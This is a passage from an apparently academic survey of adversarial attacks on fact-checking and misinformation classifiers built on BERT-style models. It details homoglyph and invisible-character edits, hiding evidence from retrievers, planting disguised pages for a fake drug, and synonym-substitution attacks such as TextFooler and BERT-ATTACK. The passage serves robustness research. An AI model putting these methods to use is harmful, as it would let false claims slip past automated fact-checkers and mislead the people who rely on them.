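Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of edit: homoglyphs, zero-width characters (which they call "invisible characters"), reordering controls and deletion controls. They attacked eight models from Facebook, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The tasks were translation, detecting toxic comments, picking out names, recognising emotions and textual entailment. Textual entailment is the closest of the five to fact-checking.

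The attacks could make up to five edits to each text. Each edit was a homoglyph, a zero-width character, a reordering, or an extra letter followed by a backspace. The program started with 32 random sets of edits, without ranking words first, and combined them over at most ten rounds. It kept a new set whenever it did at least as much damage as the old one. This comes to roughly 350 queries per text.

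A RoBERTa entailment model assigned a 99.8% probability to a contradiction between "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud". Inserting a few zero-width spaces reduced that to 0.3%. In a larger test, the attacker picked one of the three possible labels and tried to make the model output it. With five edits, this succeeded up to 80.0% of the time. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because the target was the correct label in about a third of the trials. If all of those trials succeeded, the attack reached its target in about 70% of the others. The success rate was 79.6% when the attacker saw only the model's chosen label, so hiding the probabilities gave almost no protection.

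The other results were similar. Attacks with five edits succeeded up to 90.2% of the time on a BERT model that labels names and up to 79.2% on an emotion classifier. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions lowered the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. Zero-width characters had no effect on any of these three models. Boucher and colleagues suggested that the training data had included such characters or, more likely, that the models' tokenisers ignored them. BERT's code supports the second explanation for at least the BERT model and the emotion classifier, which is built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with the same tokeniser.

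The team also compared its edits with five older attacks that leave visible changes, including DeepWordBug, which makes typing errors, and PWWS, which substitutes synonyms. With ten edits, the new attacks were about as successful against the RoBERTa entailment model as the old ones. Their advantage was therefore that the edits are invisible, which also lets an attacker make many more of them without being noticed.

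Later results depend heavily on the model attacked, as tests on detectors of machine-written text show. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020), replacing every "e" and "a" with a Cyrillic look-alike left a RoBERTa detector recognising only 0.26% of machine-written texts. Those two letters make up about a fifth of letters in English text. Creanga and Dinu also replaced a fifth of the characters, choosing from a wider range, but their RoBERTa detector still recognised 59%. Replacing more characters made no further difference.

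Neither figure applies directly to fact-checking. Creanga and Dinu also tried changing words one at a time and found no useful replacement in 49 of 50 texts, probably because the detector relies on small signs spread across the whole text. But a verdict on a short claim can depend on one word, so an attacker who knows which word doesn't need to alter a fifth of the letters.

### Character attacks on misinformation classifiers

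Three teams in the 2024 CheckThat! contest built their attacks around homoglyphs, or look-alike characters. The simplest attacks came from Valle-Aguilera and colleagues, whose brute-force searches go through a text in order. At each word, the program replaces a random letter with a random homoglyph from a software library. The library has no homoglyph for "m", so if the program picks that letter, it picks again. The team considered the choice of homoglyph unimportant, but it must matter for some victim classifiers, since BERT may have one homoglyph in its vocabulary and not another.

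The program deletes any token that is only one character long. Most such tokens are punctuation marks, for which homoglyphs are harder to find, and the team reasoned that a quotation mark can determine a label by itself. Many of the successful edits to short texts were deleted punctuation. Part of this attack's success therefore comes from deletion rather than homoglyphs, and readers can see that a quotation mark is missing. The rule is also risky for fact-checking, because a single digit is a one-character token. Deleting the "3" from "3 children" could change the correct verdict.

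Roadhouse and colleagues altered only the words that masking had ranked as important. Their program replaces random letters in each word with look-alikes. It submits the versions with the fewest replacements first and may end up replacing every letter. The team first used its own table of look-alikes, but found it too limited to be effective and switched to a library.

They also tried a version that changes only letters at the beginning and end of a word. Overall, it did worse than changing letters at random positions. Random positions let the program try many more combinations, which may matter more than where any one letter falls. Position may still have some effect because WordPiece matches from the left. A foreign letter at the end of "records" may leave "record" intact as a piece, while one at the beginning breaks up the word. The restricted version combines these two cases because it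 replaces letters at both ends.

The evidence is mixed on whether the older BiLSTM resists homoglyphs better than BERT. In one fact-checking example, random homoglyphs flipped BERT's and RoBERTa's verdicts with two changes each, but needed 14 against the BiLSTM. In contrast, the genetic search by Demirok and colleagues needed more queries per fact-checking text against BERT (about 80) than against the BiLSTM (about 55). The search method and the choice of homoglyphs probably affect the result as much as the model under attack does.

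Demirok and colleagues chose their homoglyphs by hand, keeping only those they judged indistinguishable to the eye. They give the example of the claim "The capital of Turkey is Ankara". If the model can't recognize "Ankara", it loses the word that makes the claim true. Their program keeps 20 edited copies of a text for up to ten generations, and each word has a 10% chance of a new edit. Among copies that flip the verdict, the program favors those with fewer edits.

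The same program can also split words by inserting a space. One method splits a word at a random point. A second looks for a split that leaves a real word, such as the "age" in "langu age", on the theory that a valid but irrelevant word would mislead the model most. A third splits off an "a" or "i" at the beginning or end of a word, which would turn "Jamaica" into "Jamaic a", and splits at a random point if the word has neither. The second method flipped the fewest verdicts, perhaps because many words can't be split that way. The team's contest entry chose at random between homoglyphs and the third method.

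Readers can see a word split by a space, but it looks like a typo. An attacker gains an advantage by using a space instead of a zero-width character, because BERT's cleaning step deletes zero-width characters but not ordinary spaces.

Homoglyphs have little effect unless the attack chooses the right words to alter. When Demirok and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 name the two most important words in a text and put homoglyphs in those, the attack flipped 3.2% of BERT's fact-checking verdicts. When the genetic search chose the words, homoglyphs alone flipped 97%. The first attack used about two queries per text and the second about 80, so the gap also reflects the number of attempts.

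### Visible typing errors

DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) breaks up tokens without using foreign characters. It makes small typing errors in the most important words by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Only" might become "olny". Readers notice the error and usually correct it without effort, but the tokeniser splits the word into pieces that have little connection to "only".

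Spelling errors have two weaknesses that homoglyphs lack. Roadhouse and colleagues point out that spelling checkers often catch these errors. An error can also produce a different word, as when "sold" loses its first letter and becomes "old", and a reader may no longer be sure what the claim was. A homoglyph that looks right can't cause that confusion.

Typing errors are easier to mistake for accidents than homoglyphs are. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which is about disguising who wrote a text, divides attacks into "human-like" misspellings and "non-human-like" homoglyphs. People often make typing errors, and *Stumbling Blocks* (2024), another test of detectors for machine-written text, mixed several kinds in the proportions found in real typing. Hardly anyone types a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word by accident, so a program that looks for mixed alphabets will find the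 homoglyph at once and have good reason to treat it as deliberate. People are therefore less likely to notice a homoglyph than a typing error, but a system that inspects the characters is more likely to flag it.

### Disguised evidence

The same edits also work on evidence. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) imagined an attacker who wants to hide the sentences that would settle a claim. Deleting them from a web page might arouse suspicion, so the attacker disguises their characters instead. The page looks the same to visitors, but the automated fact-checker can no longer recognize the important words.

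Two forms of the attack targeted a complete FEVER system, which had to find its own evidence among the altered sentences. Its retriever ranks sentences by relevance to the claim, and a neural network then reaches a verdict by considering the five top-ranked sentences together. The first form, "Imperceptible", changed characters to lower the score for the correct verdict, as calculated by a simpler substitute classifier rather than the target system. It often changed names and main verbs. The second form, "Imperceptible_Ret", didn't use a classifier. It chose homoglyphs that lowered the evidence's relevance score, so that the retriever would pass over the sentence.

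The table's recall column shows the share of altered sentences that the retriever still found, and the last column shows the share of changed verdicts that became "not enough info". All figures are percentages.

| Attack on the evidence | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, refuted claims | Recall | To "not enough info" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Verdict, homoglyphs | 39.6 | 50.3 | 55.2 | 83.6 |
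| Verdict, reordering | 37.8 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 81.8 |
| Verdict, deletions | 38.9 | 49.7 | 60.5 | 79.4 |
| Retrieval, homoglyphs | 62.3 | 60.5 | 31.5 | 88.9 |
| Retrieval, homoglyphs, larger budget | 25.9 | 42.6 | 16.5 | 90.1 |

When both were limited to five changes, the attack on the verdict did more damage than the attack on retrieval. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the classifier is better at identifying the words that matter, while the retriever may give weight to a word like "is" merely because the claim also contains it. With more changes allowed, the attack on retrieval did more damage than the five-change attack on the verdict. The retriever found only 16.5% of the altered sentences, and accuracy on supported claims fell to 25.9%.

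Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough info" rather than the opposite verdict, because the attack hides evidence. This limits its use to someone spreading a false claim, who can escape a refutation but will seldom get a confirmation.

The attacker in these tests had the victim's retrieval model, which few outsiders would have. The disguised sentence also had to replace the original. Adding a disguised copy next to it had no effect, presumably because the retriever could still find the clean sentence. But the attacker didn't need to change many sentences. Altering one per claim lowered overall accuracy to 53.7%, and altering up to five lowered it to 45.0%.

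These conditions favor someone who controls the source over an outsider who must edit it. Boucher and colleagues give the example of a dishonest company that disguises bad news in its own financial filings so that analysts' search tools miss it. A fact-checker that relied on those filings could miss the bad news too.

### A disguised name in the claim

Someone who writes a false post may be able to stop retrieval without altering any evidence. The first FEVER system found pages and sentences by counting the words they shared with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. A name is usually the most useful word for finding the right page. If "Bowie" is spelled with a Cyrillic "о" in the claim about him, no page in an ordinary copy of Wikipedia contains that string. The search can then match only "David", "sold", "records" and "Jamaica", and may return pages about the Jamaican music industry.

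Other kinds of edit have caused similar failures. Liu and colleagues' survey of attacks on fact-checking describes one that replaces "Harvard University" with "university" and another that replaces a name with an uncommon alias. Both made retrieval less precise. When claims were rewritten in casual language, the share of correct pages that one retriever found fell from 90% to 72.2%. After these edits, the system still has a readable word to search for, though a different one, but a homoglyph in the name may leave it without any readable word.

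Boucher and colleagues' search-engine experiments come closer to the case of a disguised name. They took 100 ordinary questions, inserted between one and nine disguised characters at random positions and sent them to Google and Bing. The more edits a question contained, the fewer pages its results shared with those for the original. On Google, three reordering edits reduced the overlap to about 10%. Google ignored two of the three zero-width characters tested, while Bing had no evident protection against any of the edits. When the researchers gave disguised article titles to Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard, homoglyphs and reorderings almost always changed which web pages the chatbots cited.

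The experiments date from 2023, and the companies may have changed their systems since. They measured search results rather than verdicts, so the effect on a fact-checker is an inference, though a fairly safe one for any system that passes the claim to a search engine unaltered. BODEGA does not include retrieval, so its results may understate the harm from a disguised name.

Boucher and colleagues also describe a more dangerous use. Someone could build several websites praising a useless drug and disguise its name in the same way on all of them. A social media post could then recommend the drug under the disguised name. Readers who copy the name into a search engine would find mostly the fake sites, because no other pages contain that exact string. Readers who type the name themselves would avoid this problem.

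An automated fact-checker doesn't retype claims. If it searches for a disguised claim exactly as posted, it could retrieve only planted evidence with the same disguise and answer "supported", a verdict that disguised evidence alone rarely produces. The attacker wouldn't need to alter an existing page or outrank genuine articles. Boucher and colleagues tested the search step by querying their own altered copies of Simple Wikipedia. Disguised queries reliably retrieved the matching disguised pages for homoglyphs and reorderings on Google, and for almost every kind of edit on Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine.

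### Where the disguise fails

Two characters that look the same in one font may differ in another, and if a font has no glyph for a rare character, most systems show a box or a question mark. Boucher and colleagues judged visibility in a single font, Unifont, which covers an unusually large part of Unicode. Homoglyph libraries also include poor matches. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) gives the example of a supposed look-alike for "7" that looks quite different. An attack that picks at random from such a library, as those of two contest teams did, will sometimes pick a character that a careful reader would notice.

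Deletion controls are the least reliable disguise. Boucher and colleagues originally described them as working in much the same way on most systems, but in a later study of search engines they found that these characters leave visible traces in most web browsers and that attackers would probably avoid them. Most systems also drop deleted text when someone copies a passage, so the attacker has to send the raw codes to the victim. Reordering depends on how each program handles text direction, which varies in some cases. Homoglyphs survive copying, but retyping removes them.

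Altering a word's characters can also limit how far a claim spreads, because a post with an altered "Bowie" may not appear when people search for Bowie. Zero-width characters cause less of this problem because some search engines ignore them, but BERT's cleaning step removes them.

Blind readers may notice character edits that sighted readers miss, because a screen reader speaks text aloud from the character codes rather than the shapes. It may mispronounce a word that contains a letter from another alphabet, spell it out or skip part of it. Boucher and colleagues defined an imperceptible edit by how the text looks on a screen, so an edit that meets their definition could still be obvious to a listener.

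## Synonyms and other word replacements

Replacing whole words avoids the main weakness of look-alike letters, which is that a check for mixed alphabets can detect them. "David Bowie only peddled records in Jamaica" contains only ordinary English letters, so it passes that check. But readers can see that the text is different, and the attack succeeds only if the new word leaves the correct verdict unchanged. That depends largely on where the attacker gets the word.

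### Where the words come from

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the sets. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. PWWS will try all three, and it has no filter to remove the wrong ones. In its attacks on news reports, it changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a report about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood.

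TextFooler and the genetic attack use word vectors instead. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The usual measure of how close two vectors *u* and *v* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two word vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. "Good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences, so their ordinary vectors are close together. Counter-fitting, a correction published by Mrkšić and colleagues in 2016, moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. TextFooler considers up to 50 of the nearest words according to the corrected vectors, and the genetic attack considers eight.

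Counter-fitting handles antonyms well, but each word still has one vector for all its senses. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" could therefore become "broke". Related words that are not synonyms also stay close together. For example, TextFooler changed the location in a news report about arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia.

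BERT-ATTACK, BAE and CLARE get their replacement words from masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the rest of the sentence. Their suggestions usually suit the grammar and the subject, which a thesaurus can't guarantee. But the models learn which words are likely in a given place, not which words have the same meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad".

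Large language models are the newest source of replacements. Unlike with the other sources, an attacker can ask a model to reword a whole sentence and keep its meaning. The usual problem is that the model changes more than the attack needs, and may drop or repeat information.

### TextFooler on one claim

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) describes TextFooler as a ranking step followed by a series of filters. The example below applies each step to the Bowie claim, using invented candidate words and probabilities.

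1. TextFooler ranks the words by importance. With the scores used earlier, the order is "only", "Jamaica", "sold", "records", "Bowie", "David", "in".
2. It removes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The lists it uses also contain "in" and "only", so it leaves both alone.
3. For "Jamaica", it collects the nearest words in the corrected vectors, up to 50, and discards any with a cosine below 0.7. Suppose "Jamaican", "Trinidad" and "Barbados" remain.
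4. It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech. "Jamaican" is an adjective here, so it goes.
5. It puts each remaining word into the text and compares the new text with the old one, using a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. It drops candidates that score below a set limit.
6. It submits the surviving versions to the victim. If several flip the verdict, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the victim's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

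Suppose "Trinidad" lowers the probability of "refuted" from 0.88 to 0.70, and changing "sold" to "peddled" then lowers it to 0.45. The verdict flips, and the claim now reads "David Bowie only peddled records in Trinidad". The evidence about worldwide sales still refutes this claim, so it is an adversarial example by the earlier definition, but it is no longer the falsehood the attacker wanted to spread.

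Jin and colleagues added the stop-word filter to preserve grammar, but it also happens to protect this claim, because it covers many of the small words that decide whether a claim is true. The sentence comparison protects the claim much less. When Jin and colleagues removed the comparison, accuracy under attack on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, so it had been blocking a fair number of replacements that would have fooled the classifier. On SNLI, an entailment dataset with sentences about as short as FEVER claims, accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Accuracy on SNLI had little room to fall, but Jin and colleagues also note that the sentence model is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under 20 tokens.

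### BERT-ATTACK on the same claim

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks the words by masking them and keeps only a set share from the top of the list. It then runs the complete text through BERT once, without masking the word to be replaced, and takes the model's top predictions for every position. Li, Ma and colleagues explain the lack of masking with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack masked "cat", "dog" would fit just as well, whereas a model given the word "cat" is more likely to suggest something close to it.

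For "only", the guesses might include "just", "also" and "never". BERT-ATTACK drops any guess that is a stop word. "Just" is on the standard list, so the filter removes the one good synonym and keeps the other two. A second filter removes antonyms, but the attack applies it only when the victim classifies sentiment, not in fact-checking. The attack then submits "David Bowie also sold records in Jamaica". If the victim stops answering "refuted", the attack records a success. But worldwide sales do not refute the new claim, so the victim is right to change its answer.

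Unlike TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK does not reliably protect words of this kind. One of its published examples changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The victim model had to compare the sentence with a statement that all of the rooms have balconies, and the edit changed its answer from contradiction to neutral. Li, Ma and colleagues present this as an edit that wouldn't mislead a person, which is debatable because, strictly speaking, neither "some" nor "many" rules out "all".

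Words that BERT's tokeniser splits into pieces need an extra step. The attack collects guesses for each piece, forms every combination and uses BERT to find the most plausible ones. With 36 guesses per piece, a three-piece word produces 46,656 combinations. This step is slow, and BODEGA's tests left it out.

### Fitting the gap

One of the most common faults of these attacks is that they change the claim's meaning, which results from how they find replacement words. In the earlier claim "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film", a masked model estimates how probable each word is in place of "1986". Almost any recent year is plausible there, as are words like "comedy", so "1987" scores well because it fits the context, just as a synonym would. Since "1986" has no true synonym, any replacement changes what the claim means.

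*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* reports that BERT-ATTACK made this change and similar ones. It changed a film's age from "8 years old" to "1 years old" and a football player's team to the "special francisco 49ers". In a sentence from the propaganda task, it changed the number of legs on Odin's horse Sleipnir from eight to six. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate replacements are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

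Leaving the word visible makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them. BAE and CLARE mask the word, so they rely more heavily on filters. BAE takes BERT's 50 best suggestions, drops any that change the text too much according to a sentence comparison like TextFooler's, and requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original. "1987" passes the part-of-speech filter, and so does "bad" as a replacement for "good". BAE can also insert a word next to an important one. The part-of-speech filter doesn't apply to inserted words because they have no original to match. Insertion is fairly harmless in a review, where "This film" can become "This lovely film", but adding "never" to a claim reverses its meaning.

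CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, developed, has three kinds of edit. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. At each position, it considers every word *z* that passes two tests:

p(z | context) > k and sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

Here p is the masked model's probability for *z*, and sim compares the original text *x* with the edited text x_z. From the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct label. It then keeps the best of the three edits for each position and applies the kept edits, starting with the most effective, until the verdict flips. For the seven-word Bowie claim, CLARE compares about 21 edits and keeps seven.

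The extra freedom makes CLARE more effective. On news topics, it succeeded 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded 63.4% of the time and changed 7.9%. But a merge can keep one of the two words and delete the other. If CLARE merged "only sold" into "sold", it would remove the word that makes the claim about Bowie false.

### How many replacements are synonyms

To see what these attacks do in practice, Chiang and Lee examined an existing collection of successful attacks on classifiers that sort news reports into four topics. For each replaced word, a program identified the original word's sense in its sentence and looked up WordNet's synonyms for that sense and for the word's other senses. It then sorted the replacements into five groups. The table gives the percentage in each group for attacks on a BERT classifier.

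| Attack | Words replaced | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Another form of the word | Antonym | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 26,600 | 16.2 | 73.2 | 3.9 | 0 | 6.7 |
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 90.9 |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 89.4 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Chiang and Lee put PWWS's first two shares at 20.2% and 75.4%. By either count, at most about a fifth of its replacements are synonyms in the right sense. The shares were similar for three other victim models. Chiang and Lee consider wrong-sense synonyms invalid because they change the meaning, and most changes of form, such as "recommends" to "recommend", invalid because they usually break the grammar.

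Few of the candidate replacements that Chiang and Lee examined were synonyms in the right sense. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced and collected 30 candidates for each from three sources. The corrected word vectors supplied an average of 0.22 such synonyms per word. BERT supplied 0.14 when it could see the original word and 0.08 when the word was masked, which supports leaving the word visible. (Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-ATTACK and the visible word to BAE, but the papers that introduced the two attacks describe the reverse.) The corrected vectors supplied no antonyms, while BERT supplied a few.

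The 0.8% figure for TextFooler is a low estimate of its acceptable replacements, because WordNet's synonym sets are narrow and no one checked the whole "other" group by hand. "Terrible" for "poor" service, which Garg and Ramakrishnan offer as a good replacement, would fall under "other". Chiang and Lee consider most words in this large group unrelated to the originals, and their examples include "Canada" for "Federal" in a company's name. The result for PWWS is harder to dismiss, because its words come from WordNet and most of them still belong to the wrong sense.

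### Why claims are harder to reword

A wrong replacement matters more in a claim than in a news report or a film review. If arthritis patients in Singapore become bursitis patients in Malaysia, a news report is inaccurate, but its topic and correct label stay the same. A film review can also keep its correct label after a few odd replacements, because the rest of it expresses the same opinion. Changing a claim in this way produces a different claim, which has to be compared with the evidence again.

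People's judgements of attacked texts fit this. Li, Ma and colleagues asked three people to label 100 original and 100 attacked texts for each task. On film reviews, their accuracy fell from 91% on the originals to 85% on the attacked versions. On entailment, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, it fell from 90% to 70%. Jin and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two tasks with TextFooler. People gave the original and attacked versions the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of entailment pairs. The samples are small, but in both studies the attacks affected people's labels more on entailment than on film reviews.

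Li, Ma and colleagues attribute their result to the words that the two sentences share. If an attack changes a shared word in one sentence, people can no longer easily tell whether both sentences are about the same thing. Claims and their evidence usually share a name, so this explanation should apply to fact-checking too.

Short claims are also harder to attack. Against BERT, TextFooler changed about 6% of the words in long film reviews and 18.5% in SNLI sentences, which average eight words. Replacing a single word in a seven-word claim changes 14% of the text. A short sentence also gives a masked model little context for predicting replacements. For this reason, Li, Ma and colleagues preferred to attack the longer sentence in an entailment pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues did the same with CLARE, and didn't change any word that occurred in both sentences. The equivalent in fact-checking would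 be to edit the evidence instead of the claim, but someone posting a false claim usually can't edit the evidence.

Some words in a claim can be replaced much more freely than others. The table lists changes from published attacks and simple examples of safe changes.

| Part of the claim | Usually safe | Changes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A familiar alias | "San" to "special" in "San Francisco" |
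| Dates and numbers | "eight" to "8" | "1986" to "1987" |
| Quantifiers and limits | "only" to "just" | "only" to "also" |
| Negation | "did not" to "didn't" | "did not have" to "did include" |
| Actions and relations | "bought" to "purchased" | "directed" to "produced" |
| Kinds of thing | "film" to "movie" | "athlete" to "maid" |

In the first four rows, the safe changes are mostly different ways of writing the same thing, and an attacker soon runs out of them. Only the last two rows offer a choice of synonyms. In the Bowie claim, the attacker can therefore safely replace "sold" and "records", and can change "only" to "just". "Sold" and "records" ranked third and fourth in the invented importance scores, behind "only" and "Jamaica", so an attack would not start with the words that are safest to replace.

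A near-synonym can also be safe for one verdict but not for the other. In an example from Jin and colleagues, evidence that a kid with a red hat is running supports "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", because "girl" is more specific. In a supported claim, a more general word is safer, because evidence that a girl is running also shows that a kid is running. In a refuted claim, a more specific word is safer. Evidence that someone was never an athlete also rules out that they were a sprinter, but evidence that they were never a sprinter does not rule out that they were an athlete. A negation in the claim reverses both rules. None of the filters described above checks whether a replacement is broader or narrower than the original, or which verdict the claim started with.

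### Chained attacks and a synonym dictionary

Two teams in the 2024 CheckThat! contest combined these sources. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) chained attacks together, running a second wherever the first had failed. They built their first chain on BERT-ATTACK and lowered the minimum score for a suggested word from 0.3 to 0.2, which admits words less closely related to the original. Their program then tried up to six rounds of edits, changing more words each time.

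Each round accepts more doubtful words than the one before. Only the first round filters the suggestions. From the third round on, the list of candidates grows by 36 per round, and the last round adds punctuation marks and digits. If the verdict still hasn't flipped, the genetic attack runs with a population of 40 texts instead of the usual 20. This finds flips efficiently, but the texts that are hardest to flip receive the worst replacements, such as digits, which will rarely preserve a claim's meaning when substituted for a word.

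The second chain begins with a greedy search that takes its replacement words from the corrected vectors, then runs TextFooler on the examples where that search fails. Finally, the team ran CLARE by itself, which gave its best results on fact-checking. CLARE was so slow that the team didn't use it on news articles or rumour threads.

Lewoniewski and colleagues then read some of the changes. About half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original meaning, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. The soundtrack edit would not help someone spread the original falsehood, because it corrected the claim.

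In *Palöri at CheckThat! 2024 Shared Task 6*, He, Song and Massey (2024) began with a version of BERT-ATTACK that used RoBERTa. This attack flipped many verdicts but often changed the meaning of the text. For example, the model's replacements for "love" in "I love you" might include "miss", "forgive" or "hate".

The GloTa attack uses a purpose-built synonym dictionary. For each word in a large collection of film reviews, the dictionary lists the nearest words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. GloTa looks up each important word and tries up to 30 candidates. If the word isn't in the dictionary, GloTa gets suggestions from RoBERTa, ranked by closeness in meaning using BLEURT, a model that scores the similarity of two texts. It stops once it has replaced half the words in the text, or 80 words.

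GloTa's dictionary was built from film reviews, which lack much of the vocabulary of the contest's texts, so GloTa often had to fall back on RoBERTa. He and colleagues think this explains why the new method preserved meaning only slightly better than the old one overall, and slightly worse on fact-checking. The missing words probably include many of the names in FEVER claims. If so, the words that most need an exact replacement were replaced using RoBERTa, the source whose suggestions depend least on meaning. He and colleagues suggest building the dictionary from the contest's own texts, which would fill the gaps but wouldn't create synonyms for names.

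### Small edits from a language model's rephrasing

TREPAT, from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, splits a language model's rephrasing into small changes. It first separates the claim from the evidence, then splits both into sentences and long sentences into phrases. A language model then writes five rephrasings of each fragment. In one example from the paper, the model rephrases "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease".

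A standard algorithm for comparing sequences lines up the two versions and finds three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". The first two replace several words at once, which a word-by-word attack can't do. TREPAT runs a beam search over these changes, keeping the five best texts at each stage. If it runs out of changes, it prompts the language model to rephrase the best text so far.

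TREPAT discards any change that only adds or only deletes words. When a language model moves a phrase to another part of the sentence, the comparison shows a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and applying just one of them would lose the phrase or repeat it. This rule would also prevent TREPAT from deleting "only" from the Bowie claim. TREPAT also discards changes that affect more than two-thirds of a fragment or more than a third of the whole text.

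Five of the six language models tested for rephrasing performed almost equally well on fact-checking claims. The models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in its rephrasings. The main tests used OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters. The most effective of six prompts asked for a less formal style.

The main tests used BODEGA's 405 fact-checking texts but allowed only 50 queries per text. Two of the attacked classifiers were built on Google's Gemma language models. The table shows the confusion rate, in per cent, for BERT-ATTACK, BeamAttack and two versions of TREPAT. One version of TREPAT submits the rephrasings whole, and the other splits them into small edits.

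| Victim | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 33.3 | 12.3 | 79.0 | 57.5 |
| BERT | 30.9 | 10.1 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 31.9 | 10.4 | 56.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 33.1 | 11.1 | 54.8 | 34.1 |

Whole rephrasings flipped the most verdicts against every victim classifier. Splitting them into small edits kept the texts closer to the originals but flipped many fewer verdicts. Against the Gemma classifiers, the small edits did barely better than BERT-ATTACK. The limit of 50 queries also favours TREPAT, because the other two attacks use most of their queries to rank the words first. With a limit of 250, BeamAttack did better than TREPAT on average across all of BODEGA's tasks.

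Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with those of the best competing attack, without knowing which was which. They were told to treat a changed fact, such as a number, as a more serious fault in fact-checking than in news articles. When they had a preference on fact-checking texts, they chose TREPAT 65.8% of the time for preserving meaning, but only 40.5% of the time for sounding natural. Across all tasks, they agreed on 75% of the judgements about meaning and 63% of those about naturalness. The comparison shows that TREPAT preserves meaning better than its competitors, but it doesn't measure how often TREPAT does so.

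In the film claim, BERT-ATTACK changed the year, while TREPAT produced "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true. In another example, the claim was that Colin Kaepernick starts for the San Francisco 49ers, and the evidence stated that the team had selected him in the 2011 draft. After TREPAT's edits, the evidence mentioned the draft twice but no longer mentioned the team. The paper presents this as repetition, but the edit also removed the only link between the player and the team, so it would be reasonable for a classifier to stop labeling the claim "supported".

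Language models also tend to soften crude or offensive wording, which is common in texts about misinformation. TREPAT's filters remove most of these euphemisms because they differ too much from the original, so the attack has fewer usable edits for such texts.

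## Stealth constraints and how they are measured

The filters in TextFooler, CLARE and TREPAT are stealth constraints, which limit how far an edited text may depart from the original. Researchers also use many of the same measures after an attack to judge the quality of its edits. They automate this because having people judge every edited text is slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out.

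After a stealthy edit, the text should look the same, mean the same, read naturally and keep its correct verdict. In images, looking the same is usually enough to keep the correct label. A slightly altered photograph of a panda that still looks like a panda is still a picture of one. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, use this example to show why text is harder, because adding "not" to a sentence barely changes how it looks but can reverse its meaning.

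For each demand, the table gives an edit that passes a common test but does not meet the demand. The two film reviews are TextFooler edits collected in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020).

| Demand | Common automatic tests | Passes a test but fails the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Looks the same | Edit distance, share of words changed | A "7" replaced by a poor look-alike |
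| Means the same | Similarity of word or sentence vectors, BLEURT | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Reads naturally | Part-of-speech match, grammar checker, perplexity | "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" |
| Keeps its correct verdict | Usually none, so similarity stands in | "1986" to "1987" |

### Appearance

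The usual test of appearance is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The share of words changed is a coarser version. Both measure changes to the stored text, not to what appears on screen. A perfect homoglyph and a poor one each count as one edit. Storing "only" backwards between two direction codes counts as five edits, although the word looks the same, while changing a year from 1986 to 1987 counts as one.

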